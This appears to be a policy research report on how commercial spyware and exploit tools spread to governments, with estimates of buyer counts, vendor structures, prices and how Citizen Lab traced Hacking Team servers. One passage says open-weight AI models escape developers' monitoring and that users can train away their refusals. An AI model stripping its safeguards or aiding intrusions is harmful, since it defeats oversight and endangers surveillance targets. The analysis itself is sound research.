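# How advanced hacking tools spread to states and groups that could not build them

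## How governments obtain hacking tools, and how their spread is measured

Advanced hacking tools let an operator get into someone's phone or computer, usually without the owner noticing, and read messages, copy files or switch on the microphone. For a long time only a small number of states could make them. John Scott-Railton (2022) said in *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* that this was the case less than twenty years earlier. He is a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates attacks on journalists and activists. Since about 2011 many governments that could not build such tools have bought them from private firms, and since 2025 AI models have offered another route. The firms' products, sold mostly to governments, are called commercial intrusion software. Those that collect data from the device are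 called spyware.

The spread of these tools is hard to measure because a working intrusion has several parts, different suppliers provide them, and a government can have some parts without the others.

### The parts of an intrusion

An intrusion usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets an outsider do something the maker did not intend. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to get in or gain control. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix, so keeping a device up to date does not protect its owner. Google's *Buying Spying* (2024), a survey of the spyware industry by the company's Threat Analysis Group, contrasts zero-day exploits with n-day exploits, which use publicly known flaws. An n-day exploit still works on any device that lacks the fix, and fixes can take a long time to arrive. In December 2022, Google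 found a campaign against Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates that relied in part on a graphics-driver flaw. The chip designer Arm had fixed the flaw that January, but Samsung's latest firmware did not yet include the fix.

An attacker usually needs several exploits to take over a modern phone, because the operating system runs each app in a sandbox that keeps it away from other apps' data. Typically one exploit runs code on the device, another breaks out of the sandbox and a third gains full control. Google calls the set an exploit chain and says that a chain often contains three or four zero-day exploits. Some chains work only if the victim taps a link (one-click), while others need nothing from the victim (zero-click). A single software change can break a chain. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, had a zero-click chain that depended on how iPhones handled GIF images,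 and it stopped working when Apple moved that handling into a stricter sandbox.

Once the attacker has full control of the phone, they install the implant, the program that collects data and sends it out. Command-and-control servers send commands to the implant and receive the data it collects. Operators pick the target, write the message that carries the link, and interpret the data.

A vendor sells nearly all the parts of a hacking capability as one package. In *Countering cyber proliferation*, DeSombre, Shires and colleagues (2021) divide offensive capability into vulnerability research, malware, command and control, operational management, and training and support, and describe what NSO Group does in each area. They find the firm least active in operational management, since it says that its customers choose the targets, and public information about the targets fits that. They are less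 sure about the firm's claim that it conducts no operations at all, because it provides the infrastructure for operations and helps customers during them.

According to Google, Intellexa, the alliance of firms behind the Predator spyware, offered to set up the hardware and software at the customer's premises and train the users. For one year, it would also supply a new exploit whenever a patch disabled the current one. Without that guarantee, the spyware might stop working at the next phone update. The customer had to arrange only its own cloud services, internet domains and operators.

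Vendors themselves buy flaws and exploits from independent researchers and brokers, and some assemble products from several firms' work. Google traces one case in which Variston, a Spanish company, supplies a framework for delivering exploits to Protected AE, which adds its own spyware and infrastructure and sells the result to a government or a local broker. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) examines such intermediaries, whose relationships range from exploit research to training services. Intermediaries make customers harder to count, because the firm that wrote an exploit may not know which government used it.

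### Routes to the capability

A state that builds its own tools needs a steady supply of specialists. Scott-Railton mentions access to doctoral students in cryptography and computer science, and to domestic firms that sell only to their own government or a few allies. A state that buys a licence can pay for the tool instead of employing most of these specialists. Vendors in the same market also sell individual exploits and hack-for-hire services, in which the seller carries out the break-in. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists criminal groups and other non-state actors among the market's customers.

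Hiring a contractor falls somewhere between building and buying. DeSombre and colleagues describe the case of the UAE, which had limited offensive capability until 2008. That year, a consultancy run by the former US counter-terrorism coordinator Richard Clarke helped it set up a surveillance agency. From 2010 the US firm Cyberpoint supplied former American intelligence officers, who found flaws in targets' systems, built or acquired malware and assisted in operations. In 2016, about eight years after the consultancy began its work, the government moved the programme to DarkMatter, an Emirati company with its own operations, and several Cyberpoint employees went with it. UAE officials reportedly saw the arrangement as a way around export controls, which restrict the export of products more easily than the movement of engineers between employers.

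A state can also obtain hacking tools by taking apart foreign malware found on its own networks and reusing it. DeSombre and colleagues describe a Russian contractor, under the cover name ENFER, that allegedly did this with a zero-day exploit from a 2014–2015 campaign. Russian researchers attributed the campaign to a member of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The contractor reportedly removed the safeguards against reuse and used the exploit in other intrusions. Part of the evidence on ENFER comes from confidential conversations, so outsiders cannot check it. It is much more widely accepted that Russia, North Korea and China all reused EternalBlue, an exploit allegedly of US origin. Reusing an exploit requires no seller or licence, but the user gets no replacement when the software maker fixes the flaw.

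The newest route is an AI model that can do some of the work of finding flaws, writing exploits or running an attack. Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others use the model through the developer's or a partner's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, explains why this difference matters so much for misuse. The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, tighten its filters, cut off an account or shut the system down. None of this works once the weights are public, and a capable user can train away the model's refusals. Zhang concedes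 that access is a spectrum, with gated releases in the middle, but there is still a clear dividing line where anyone can download the weights. Testers often measure what a model can do in an attack with a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the model tries to get from a starting point to some goal. Zhang stresses that the tools available, the time allowed and the skill of any human taking part can all change the result, so two scores are comparable only if the set-ups were similar.

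### States with engineers and states with money

Scott-Railton's testimony roughly divides states into "Tier A" states, which can use their own people to carry out sophisticated hacking that the target does not notice, and "pay-to-play" customers, which may lack the engineers but "do have checkbooks". He names the US, France, the UK, Israel, Russia, China and Australia among the Tier A states, and says a growing list of other governments are developing their own capabilities. Korzak (2026), in *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*, makes a similar division and notes that limits on the trade fall hardest on smaller states that lack the money or talent to build tools in house, so those states can present the limits as a rule made by the haves for the have-nots.

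Here, a frontier actor is a state or laboratory that can develop the most advanced capability itself, and every other state or group is a non-frontier actor. Frontier actors include laboratories because private companies develop the leading AI models.

Scott-Railton thought in 2022 that the commercial hacking industry probably could not match the US government but that some companies were getting closer. He quoted Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, as saying that NSO Group's capabilities rivalled those of a handful of states. Counts of zero-days also suggest that commercial vendors have advanced capabilities. DeSombre and colleagues used a Project Zero list of 129 that attackers had exploited since 2014. Researchers had publicly attributed 72 of them, including 14 to private companies, more than to any single state. Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered 25 in 2023 and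 tied 20 to commercial vendors. According to Decipher's *Google* (2026), Google tracked 42 for 2025 and attributed 18 to vendors and 15 to state-sponsored espionage groups.

These numbers can't be read as a trend, since one is a multi-year list, one covers what a single team found, and one covers everything Google tracked in a year. They also count exploits by who developed or supplied them, not by who used them. Still, it seems safe to say that vendors supply a substantial part of the most advanced tools in use.

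The division into two groups is coarse. The UAE had money but few engineers in 2008, and looked rather different by 2016. Zhang's finer scheme grades attackers separately on technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A pay-to-play government would rank high on money and perhaps low on skill, while a small group of expert criminals might rank high on skill and low on money. The two would benefit from different things, and either can be held back by a lack of organisational capacity (the people, procedures and infrastructure that turn a tool into successful operations).

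### Counting adopters

A state counts as an adopter if there is evidence that it has bought commercial intrusion software at least once. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the number of adopters above 80 in 2023 (The Record, *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*, 2023), and press accounts of British assessments put it at about 100 by 2026.

By this definition the number can only rise, because a state that bought one licence in 2013 and let it lapse remains an adopter. The number excludes states that built their own tools or reused someone else's. This count of states is also easy to confuse with other counts. For NSO Group alone, Citizen Lab traced servers to 36 operators in 2018, probably separate agencies, and tied Pegasus to operations in 45 countries, while the company reportedly had 60 customers in 2019. One state can have several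 agencies with licences, and an operator can infect phones abroad, so none of these figures gives the number of buying states. Korzak describes a market in which vendors, purchasers and export licences are largely hidden, so the true number may be higher than any published one.

A purchase also does not show how much a state can do with what it bought. In *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall* (2024), Annabel W, an NCSC analyst, recounts how the agency's analysts considered whether to assess how sophisticated a product is, how well it meets the buyer's needs, who has access to it, or how accessible it is to others, and decided to assess all four. Counting adopters measures only who has gained access by purchase.

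### Three meanings of lag

People who say that a capability takes some number of years to spread may have any of several intervals in mind.

- **Time from first use to first purchase** runs from the first known use of a capability by a frontier actor to the first known purchase of something equivalent by a non-frontier actor. Both dates usually come to light late, through leaks or forensic work, so the interval can come out too long or too short.
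- **Release-date lag** is the number of months between the release of a closed AI model and that of an open-weight model with comparable test results. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI, for capabilities in general rather than for hacking.
- **Substitution time** is how long a given actor needs to get an adequate replacement, by any route, for a tool it is denied.

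An invented example shows how much measures of spread can differ. State A, a frontier actor, first uses a zero-click phone tool in January of year 1, and a vendor sells an equivalent to State B five years later, in January of year 6. In March of year 7, a laboratory releases a closed model that completes a certain attack on a cyber range. An open-weight model that does the same is released in December, so the release-date lag is nine months. The next month, sanctions cut State B off from its vendor. B already has an offer from a competitor and resumes operations after a substitution time of six weeks. If no vendor had been willing to sell, B could have downloaded the open-weight model the same day, but it might still have needed a year or more to hire people who could use it to carry out successful intrusions.

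Substitution time is the hardest of these to observe, and it determines whether denying somebody a tool achieves much. Scott-Railton warned that other companies would try to fill the gap if NSO Group went bankrupt, in effect predicting that customers with money would find a replacement quickly.

### Price, cost per target and the cost of an operation

In the Intellexa offer that Google describes, the purchase price was €8 million. For that, the buyer could keep implants running on 10 phones at a time and make up to 100 infections in total.

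Cost per target is the price divided by the number of people the buyer spies on. If the Intellexa customer used all 100 infections on different people, each would cost €80,000. But phones often need infecting again, and Scott-Railton mentions a journalist in El Salvador whom a Pegasus operator hacked more than forty times. Under Intellexa's terms, forty infections of one person would use up €3.2 million of the licence. He believes Pegasus licences often limit only the number of simultaneous infections, so a customer with ten licences that moves quickly from phone to phone might reach hundreds of people in a year, which would lower its cost per target.

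The cost of running an operation, beyond the licence, includes servers, domains, failed attempts, and pay for operators and analysts. With an open-weight model, the purchase price is zero and running costs make up nearly all of the expense, the most visible being the computing time for each attempted attack. Low running costs do not help a buyer who cannot afford the purchase price. In Zhang's scheme, the second-lowest grade of financial capacity ends at $50,000, which is less than the price per infection in the Intellexa offer, and Intellexa did not sell infections individually.

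## How many states have bought intrusion software, 2011 to 2026

Public estimates of how many governments have bought commercial intrusion software range from at least 74 in March 2023 to about 100 in April 2026. The lowest comes from two researchers who published their list of governments. The others come from British and American officials, who gave numbers but did not name the governments. The British figures suggest that between two and eight states a year have become buyers since 2023, no faster than the average for the decade before.

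### Carnegie's list of governments

Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023) that at least 74 governments had contracted with private firms for spyware or digital forensics technology between 2011 and 2023. They looked for evidence that a government had bought and used the tools, and recorded who sold them and what the government's agencies did with them. According to the dataset's description, the evidence comes from research and advocacy groups such as Citizen Lab, Privacy International and Access Now, and from newspapers such as Haaretz and the Financial Times. The list therefore includes only governments whose purchases or attacks someone has noticed and written about.

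Digital forensics tools copy data from phones that the police have physically seized. Feldstein and Kot include them because they are about as intrusive as spyware, but they are no use against someone in another country, and they fall outside commercial intrusion software as the term is used here. Excluding them removes only six governments and leaves 68, which is the better number to compare with the official counts. Five of the six (Argentina, Belarus, Botswana, Hong Kong and Myanmar) appear in the paper's table only with forensics suppliers. The sixth, China, is a borderline case, since its suppliers are mostly forensics firms but the authorities also made visitors to Xinjiang install a spyware app. Three of the 68 (the US, Israel and Russia) are also among Scott-Railton's Tier A states, which leaves 65 buyers outside that tier.

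The choice of scope matters more for where the sellers are based. Feldstein and Kot report that 56 of the 74 governments bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. But for 12 of those 56, the only such firm in the table is Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction equipment. Counting only spyware lowers the Israeli-linked share from about 76% (56 of 74) to about 65% (44 of 68). Italy and Germany are next, far behind, and their shares come mostly from two older vendors, Hacking Team and FinFisher.

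The evidence behind the entries is uneven. Canada's national police used spyware in ten investigations between 2018 and 2020, but the supplier is undisclosed. Bulgaria is on the list because of an intrusion server registered to one of its ministries. For Côte d'Ivoire and Madagascar, Feldstein and Kot write only that a likely government actor bought exploits from Cytrox, the maker of Predator. Djibouti used Pegasus for at least a year but probably shouldn't count as an adopter, because the CIA had bought the spyware on its behalf.

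Feldstein and Kot also class 44 of the governments as autocracies and 30 as democracies, and conclude that autocracies are "much likelier" to buy. Of the autocracies, 31 are electoral, meaning they hold elections that are not free and fair, and 13 are closed. Of the democracies, 16 are electoral and 14 are liberal. Without the six forensics cases, the counts are 40 and 28, nearly the same ratio.

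"Much likelier" seems a bit strong for these numbers, because they count buyers, and likelihood also depends on how many states of each type exist. If the world had equal numbers of autocracies and democracies, an autocracy would be about one and a half times as likely to be on the list. The way researchers find buyers could push the ratio in either direction. Many of the groups that supply the evidence investigate attacks on journalists and activists, so they are more likely to find a government that spies on its critics than one that uses the same product only against drug traffickers. Courts and parliaments in democracies sometimes force disclosure, which could push the ratio the other way.

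The split also depends on where the line between autocracy and democracy falls. India and Hungary both count as electoral autocracies, and counting them as democracies would change the split to 42 and 32.

### Purchases that nobody has reported

Feldstein and Kot warn that vendors use complicated corporate structures to hide their clients' identities, among other things. They also think press attention skews the data. NSO Group, FinFisher and Hacking Team appear most often, partly because they sold a lot and partly because journalists concentrated on them. A 2015 breach of Hacking Team's systems gave reporters far more material on that firm than on its competitors.

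Two figures in the same paper indicate how much the list misses. Sophie in 't Veld, rapporteur for the European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus, wrote that 22 end users in at least 14 EU member states had acquired the product. Feldstein and Kot's table lists NSO Group as a supplier to only seven EU members, and lists only 13 members with any supplier. The table therefore omits at least one EU buyer entirely and at least seven Pegasus purchases. Hacking Team's products were in use in 41 countries at the firm's height in 2015, but the table links the firm to only 30 governments. In some of the other 11 countries, the customers may have been private. Still, NSO Group and Hacking Team are two of the best-documented vendors, and the gaps are presumably larger for obscure ones.

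Governments sometimes help keep sales hidden. Feldstein and Kot report that authorities in Greece and Cyprus refused to disclose Intellexa's legal filings for sales outside the EU. A company controlled by Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, reportedly supplied Bangladesh with phone-interception equipment through a Cypriot subsidiary, although Bangladesh was not on Israel's list of approved destinations for sensitive technology. Brokers and resellers also hide buyers, and the Atlantic Council considers their lack of transparency a gap in current policy.

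### Official counts, and copies of them

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in April 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought intrusion software over the previous decade. According to The Record, the count drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The NCSC did not publish a list of the countries.

Feldstein and Kot had finished their update only weeks earlier, so the two counts are worth comparing. If the agency counted the same kind of product and "more than 80" means between 80 and 89, Feldstein and Kot had used public sources to find 76% to 85% of the buyers it knew about. The counts may not match in scope, because the Carnegie period starts in 2011 and the British one around 2013, and the British count may include some forensics customers. Still, secret intelligence seems to have added perhaps one or two dozen states to those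 that outsiders could find.

In January 2025, Michael Casey, director of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (also abbreviated NCSC), told a webinar that "nearly 100" nations had bought advanced spyware for breaking into mobile phones, according to Breaking Defense's *Nearly 100 countries have acquired cellphone spyware ‘and they’re using it’*. He gave no method, and the outlet noted that the exact number is probably classified. Since he spoke of phones, his count may leave out states that bought only tools for attacking computers. His figure may also not be independent of the British one, because the two agencies may have shared intelligence.

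The British agency's newer figure, about 100, became public around its CYBERUK conference in Glasgow on 22 April 2026. Politico reported it, and other outlets repeated it with small changes in wording that affect its meaning. In Mediafax's *Serviciile britanice*, a Romanian account of the Politico story, the agency estimates that about 100 countries have procured such software. UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*, a Ukrainian account, says they "already have" it. A country whose licence has lapsed would count under the first wording but not the second. If the agency meant current holders, its 2026 figure would measure something different from its 2023 one, and the total of all past buyers would be higher than 100. Most versions use a word for buying, so I treat "procured" as the likelier meaning.

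| Date | Source | Governments | What the count covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Feldstein and Kot | at least 74 | spyware and digital forensics, 2011–2023 | press and research groups |
| April 2023 | UK NCSC | more than 80 | spyware bought over the previous decade | classified and open sources |
| January 2025 | Michael Casey, US NCSC | nearly 100 | spyware for mobile phones | not stated |
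| April 2026 | UK NCSC | about 100 | commercial intrusion software | not stated in press accounts |

Many other publications repeat one of the two British estimates, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), an Atlantic Council study of the spyware market, gives "at least eighty" of the world's 195 countries as known buyers, citing The Record's article on the 2023 British assessment. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services* and The Independent's *Cyber attack ‘victims’ likely to increase with rising ‘hackers for hire’ demand* report the same assessment, one with "at least 80" and the other with "more than 80". LB.ua's *Британська розвідка попередила що 100 країн мають шпигунські програми для кібератак* (2026) retells Politico's story.

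Copying has also introduced an error that makes the growth look faster than it was. SC Media's *UK intelligence warns of widespread commercial spyware access by governments*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, compares the 100 countries with 80 "estimated last year", which would mean 25% growth in one year. The estimate of 80 dates from April 2023, as SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) correctly states, so the increase took three years.

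### When states first bought

The Carnegie table can't be used to count first purchases by year, which would show directly whether the spread has sped up. It names suppliers for almost every government but gives dates for only a handful, and most of those are dates of use. One of the closest to a purchase date is 2018, when Israel authorised Estonia to acquire Pegasus. Azerbaijan's operators had used surveillance technology against civil society since 2009, two years before the inventory's period begins. The underlying dataset is organised by incident, and an incident can come to light long after the contract that made it possible.

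The first version of Feldstein's inventory, from December 2020, listed at least 65 governments, nine fewer than the March 2023 version. If all nine were new buyers, that would be about four a year. But perhaps only a few of them bought for the first time in that period, because the later version added digital forensics, which accounts for around six of its 74 entries, and benefited from two years of much closer press scrutiny.

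A government's supplier gives a rougher indication of when it bought. Hacking Team and FinFisher dominated the market before NSO Group did. Hacking Team gained few new clients after its 2015 breach, and FinFisher had closed by March 2022. The table lists at least one of these two firms for 50 of the 68 governments. For another 14, it lists only newer spyware vendors, chiefly NSO Group and Cytrox. The remaining four are Canada and three customers of another vendor, DigiTask.

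Nearly three quarters of the known buyers had dealt with the first generation of large vendors, which suggests that much of the spread happened early. This evidence is limited because the leak exposed Hacking Team's customers unusually well, which inflates the early group, and because some governments may have become FinFisher customers only in its last years. However, Hacking Team's products were in use in 41 countries in 2015, which also suggests early spread. If the customers in most of those countries were governments, Hacking Team alone had by then reached about half of the 2023 British total.

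Export licences are dated, but they are a poor guide to how many states bought intrusion software. Feldstein and Kot cite research which found that EU members approved surveillance exports at least 317 times between 2015 and 2017 and refused 14 applications. In 2019 they granted 44 licences for listed cyber-surveillance items and issued 81 denials. This change reflects stricter licensing and is weak evidence about the number of buyers. The EU's figures also combine intrusion software with equipment for intercepting phone networks and monitoring internet traffic, one customer may need several licences, and a firm that exports from Israel needs an Israeli licence instead.

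### Growth since 2023

The two British figures are the best basis for a growth rate because the same agency produced both. Taken at face value, they imply 20 new buyers in three years, or about seven a year. The annual growth rate is (100 ÷ 80)^(1/3) − 1, or about 8%.

Both figures are rounded, and the difference between them is small enough that the rounding matters a great deal. "More than 80" could be anything from 80 to 89, and "about 100" might mean 95 to 105. The table below gives the extremes. Its last column assumes 195 countries in the world and shows what share of those that had not yet bought intrusion software did so in an average year.

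| Reading of the British figures | New buyers a year | Annual growth of the total | Share of remaining countries buying each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in 2023, 100 in 2026 | 6.7 | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| 89 in 2023, 95 in 2026 (slowest) | 2.0 | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 80 in 2023, 105 in 2026 (fastest) | 8.3 | 9.5% | 7.8% |

If almost no states had bought intrusion software by the start of the decade before April 2023, an average of eight or nine bought it for the first time in each year of that decade. They made up 5% to 6% of the countries that had not yet bought it. The number of new buyers per year has recently been the same or lower, while their share of the remaining countries might be slightly higher or much lower. The percentage growth in the total number of buyers has certainly fallen, but it would have fallen even with a steady number of new buyers each year, so we can't infer anything about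 demand from it.

The assumption that the count started near zero is doubtful, given Azerbaijan in 2009 and Hacking Team's reach by 2015. If 41 states had bought by 2015, only five or six a year joined them between 2015 and 2023, and fewer if other vendors had customers beyond those 41. Seven a year since 2023 would then be a modest increase, but it could easily come from rounding, because five or six is well inside the range of two to eight.

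The figures rule out a large increase in the pace. If it had doubled from eight new buyers a year to sixteen, the 2026 total would have been close to 130, which is too high to reasonably call "about 100". I think the spread has continued without any visible acceleration, but numbers this rough could hide a small acceleration or a real slowdown.

Casey's figure doesn't help much with the timing. Taken literally, "nearly 100" in January 2025 and "about 100" in April 2026 would put almost all of the growth in the 21 months to January 2025 and almost none in the next 15. It is more likely that the American and British agencies drew up their lists or rounded differently than that sales to new customers suddenly stopped.

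Even with better rounding, the dates could mislead, because an agency or a journalist can learn of a purchase years after it was made. Estonia belongs under 2018, but a researcher who learned of the deal in 2022 and recorded it under that year would date it four years late. All 20 states that the British agency added after 2023 could even have bought before 2023, and the total would be the same. More scrutiny of the industry makes this worse because it uncovers old purchases faster, so the total climbs even if sales are flat. The latest years have the opposite error and look emptier than they were, because some states that bought in 2025 will have escaped notice so far. The two errors partly cancel out, and I don't know which is larger.

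The total also cannot show whether the market is shrinking, because it still includes customers that have lapsed. In 2024 Annabel W repeated her agency's judgement that the commercial intrusion sector would almost certainly expand over the following five years. The rise to 100 fits that forecast, but it would also fit a market in which half of the old customers had stopped paying and a few new ones had signed up. Detecting a decline would require the number of states with a working licence in a given year, which none of these sources gives. The 2023 assessment, however, covered purchases "over the past decade". If the 2026 count also used a moving ten-year window, states that bought only before 2016 would have dropped out, and more than 20 new ones would have been needed to reach 100.

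The number of countries that have never bought intrusion software is shrinking. About 100 of 195 have bought it, and the rest include states that can build their own tools and small states that may never have a use for them. The number of new buyers each year must eventually fall for this reason alone, even if existing customers are buying more than ever.

Existing customers may well be using spyware against more people and a wider range of targets, which would not raise the number of states that have bought it. The 2023 British assessment, as quoted by Breaking Defense, judged that spyware was almost certainly hitting thousands of people a year. By 2026, according to Mediafax, the agency behind it saw a wider range of targets, increasingly including bankers and wealthy executives.

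Some attackers use free tools instead of buying them. Feldstein and Kot describe how APT36, a hacking group based in Pakistan, downloaded a free tool called XploitSPY from the code-sharing site GitHub, modified it lightly and used it against officials and activists. Such tools are much cruder than Pegasus, and Feldstein and Kot think it would be a good outcome if regulation forced countries like Egypt to rely on them. But a government that relied on free malware, or on an AI model, would not be counted among the hundred.

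### The sellers

The number of known sellers has risen faster than the number of known buyers. The Atlantic Council's 2024 study mapped connections between 435 entities in 42 countries. Its second edition, a year later, covered 561 entities in 46 countries. The number of entities rose 29% in that year, compared with about 8% a year for buying states.

These two totals do not separate firms that entered the market during the year from older ones that the researchers had only just found. I suspect that better research accounts for most of the increase, because one vendor can consist of many entities. Feldstein and Kot quote an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, into the companies around Tal Dilian. It found three firms called Intellexa, in Greece, Ireland and the British Virgin Islands, all owned by an Irish holding company called Thalestris. Thalestris also controlled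 at least six other companies and got part of its money from another in the Virgin Islands. That makes at least 11 legal entities around one spyware business, and a researcher who follows the ownership records one step further can add several of them to the total without any change in the market.

Renaming has a similar effect. Feldstein and Kot note that firms often change their names after a scandal. Hacking Team, for example, became Memento Labs. A database that lists both names counts the same business twice.

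Some of the growth is probably real. Feldstein and Kot describe a growing second tier of boutique spyware firms, exploit brokers and part-time hackers below the big vendors, many of them in India, the Philippines and Cyprus. They expect pressure on the largest vendors to send more business to this tier, though its products are much less capable. A government that loses its supplier needs another with working exploits for current phones, and far fewer than 561 suppliers have them.

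## Hacking Team and FinFisher: the first buyers and what they paid

Many early buyers of intrusion software got it from Hacking Team, based in Milan, or FinFisher, based in Britain and Germany. Hackers broke into FinFisher in 2014 and Hacking Team in 2015 and published prices, contracts and complaints that vendors normally keep secret.

Hacking Team and FinFisher both sold complete systems. According to Citizen Lab's *Mapping Hacking Team's "Untraceable" Spyware* (2014), Hacking Team's Remote Control System could copy a computer's files, record Skype calls and typed passwords, and switch on the camera and microphone. The firm promoted the system as able to collect data the target never sent over the internet, which a wiretap can't capture. FinFisher's main product, FinSpy, did much the same.

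### How a scan finds a customer

Before the breaches, Citizen Lab identified most of Hacking Team's customers by looking for their servers. A direct connection from a victim's computer to a police ministry would reveal who was spying, so customers sent the stolen data through relay servers in other countries before it reached a final server, the endpoint. The firm advertised this as untraceable, but each customer had its own fixed chain of relays, which researchers could follow.

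The researchers started with samples of the spyware and examined the servers behind them. These servers responded to ordinary web requests in unusual ways or used unusual security certificates. The researchers used these quirks to create six fingerprints, then searched archives of internet-wide scans for other servers that matched. Servers in different countries that used an identical certificate probably belonged to the same customer.

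To find the endpoint, the researchers used a quirk of older operating systems, which number all the packets they send in one sequence. Anyone who contacts such a server twice can tell from the numbers whether it sent anything to someone else in between. The researchers waited until a suspected endpoint was idle, sent a request to a relay, and then checked the endpoint's number again. A jump in the number meant the request had reached the endpoint through the relay. They repeated this more than ten times.

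In one case, four servers in Hong Kong, the US, the Netherlands and the UK led to a server in Mexico. The chain probably ended there, because that server contacted no other machine while answering a request and replied as fast as neighbouring machines unrelated to spyware. A count of server locations would have listed five countries for this one customer.

The inference that an endpoint in Mexico belongs to a Mexican government customer relies on Hacking Team's claim that it sold only to governments. The inference doesn't identify the agency, and it would give the wrong country if a customer kept its endpoint abroad. The packet test also fails on servers that number their packets differently or are never idle. Citizen Lab named 21 governments as suspected customers. It traced 17 through endpoints and identified the other four (Ethiopia, Oman, Panama and the United Arab Emirates) mainly from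 attacks and the material used in them.

### Checking the scans against the leaked files

After the breach, Citizen Lab (2015) reported that the Hacking Team files confirmed every country it had named. Hacking Team had publicly questioned the research, but its engineers sometimes confirmed it in internal emails.

However, Citizen Lab's scan found only 21 (68%) of the 31 countries where the leaked customer records show first sales by the end of 2013, just before the *Mapping* report came out. It missed Bahrain, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Ecuador, Luxembourg, Mongolia, Russia, Singapore, Spain and the US. Some of these may not have had a system running during the scans, so the miss rate for active customers could be lower.

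Four of the ten countries that Citizen Lab missed were EU members, compared with three of the 21 it found. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the published list made Hacking Team's customers look somewhat more authoritarian than they were.

Scans are much worse at dating purchases. The Turkish police first bought the system in 2011, but scans first detected a Turkish endpoint in November 2013. Hungary bought it in 2008, but its endpoint first appeared in June 2012. The earliest endpoint in Citizen Lab's results dates from May 2012, so the method could not have dated any earlier sale.

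Listing customers only by country can also obscure who they were. The only Nigerian buyer in the records was the government of Bayelsa, one of the country's states. Mexico had six buyers by the end of 2013, including four state governments and the national oil company.

The check is rougher for FinFisher. A 2013 Citizen Lab scan, reproduced in a court filing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014), found FinSpy servers in 25 countries. After the breach, WikiLeaks identified some customers from their requests for technical support. SecurityWeek names 16 of these customers' countries, and only about half are among the 25. The scan found nothing in Slovakia or South Africa, although iTnews' *NSW Police named as FinFisher spyware user* lists both among the three largest named customers, with 39 and 27 licences. False positives can't be counted in the same way, because the leak left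 some customers unidentified, including the largest licence holder.

So a country on a list like Citizen Lab's has very probably bought the product, but absence from the list is weak evidence that a country hasn't. If other vendors' customers are about as hard to find as Hacking Team's, the true number of customers would be around one and a half times the number listed (31 ÷ 21).

Public procurement records might not fill the gap. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* describes an email in which a Hacking Team salesperson said that a Bangladeshi tender the firm was answering asked for "social networking" surveillance equipment. Morocco bought through a middleman in the United Arab Emirates, although Hacking Team had said publicly that it didn't sell through independent agents.

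### What four customers paid

The leaked files include a client list dated 3 June 2015, on which South Korea's National Intelligence Service appears as "The 5163 Army Division". *Why did 5163 Army division send 686,000 Euros to Hacking Team?* (2015) puts the agency's payments at €448,000 in 2012 and €686,400 in total. The table compares the agency with a wealthy police force and two much poorer governments. The figures for Sudan's payment and Ethiopia's contracts come from The Intercept (2015) and Human Rights Watch (2015).

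| Customer | First sale on the client list | Price | Yearly maintenance | Devices at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, intelligence service | 2012 | €448,000 in the first year | €67,000 | 20 |
| Switzerland, Zürich cantonal police | 2014 | €486,500 by mid-2015 | none listed | not listed |
| Sudan, intelligence service | 2012 | €960,000 in the first year | €76,000 | not listed |
| Ethiopia, Information Network Security Agency | 2012 | contracts worth US$1 million in 2012 | €80,000 | not listed |

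The poorer customers did not pay less. Sudan's first-year bill was about twice South Korea's, perhaps because Sudan bought a larger package or more training, or because Hacking Team simply charged it more. A deal with the London police would have cost £385,000, according to a separate article in The Intercept (2015), but the force halted it in May 2014 after an internal review.

South Korea's intelligence agency bought ten additional target licences in August 2012 for €57,600, which raised its limit to 20 devices at a time, according to Citizen Lab's *What We Know About the South Korea NIS’s Use of Hacking Team’s RCS* (2015). If the €448,000 includes that order, the agency paid €22,400 per permitted target in the first year (€448,000 ÷ 20). By mid-2015, its total payments came to €34,320 per permitted target. In its later offer, Intellexa asked €800,000 for each phone the customer could monitor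 at one time.

The ten additional licences cost €5,760 each. At that rate, 20 licences would account for €115,200 of the 2012 bill, and the system itself for the other €332,800 (74%). Once a government had bought the system, it could therefore watch more people fairly cheaply. In December 2012 the agency asked about 30 more licences, which it apparently never bought. At €5,760 each, they would have cost €172,800 and brought the average down to about €12,400 per target.

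The amounts FinFisher's customers paid are less certain, because much of the public information comes from its price list. ProPublica found a licence listed at almost $4 million. WikiLeaks' *SpyFiles 4* counts 171 FinSpy licences sold to 64 customers. In a statement published as Scoop's *SpyFiles 4*, WikiLeaks used the price list to estimate FinFisher's revenue at around €50 million. That would be about €780,000 per customer if those 64 were the only ones, and less with any discounts. The New South Wales Police in Australia held nine licences for various products, which WikiLeaks valued at A$2.6 million. Hacking Team's records show a little over €40 million from about 70 customers, or roughly €570,000 each.

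### What the vendor had to keep supplying

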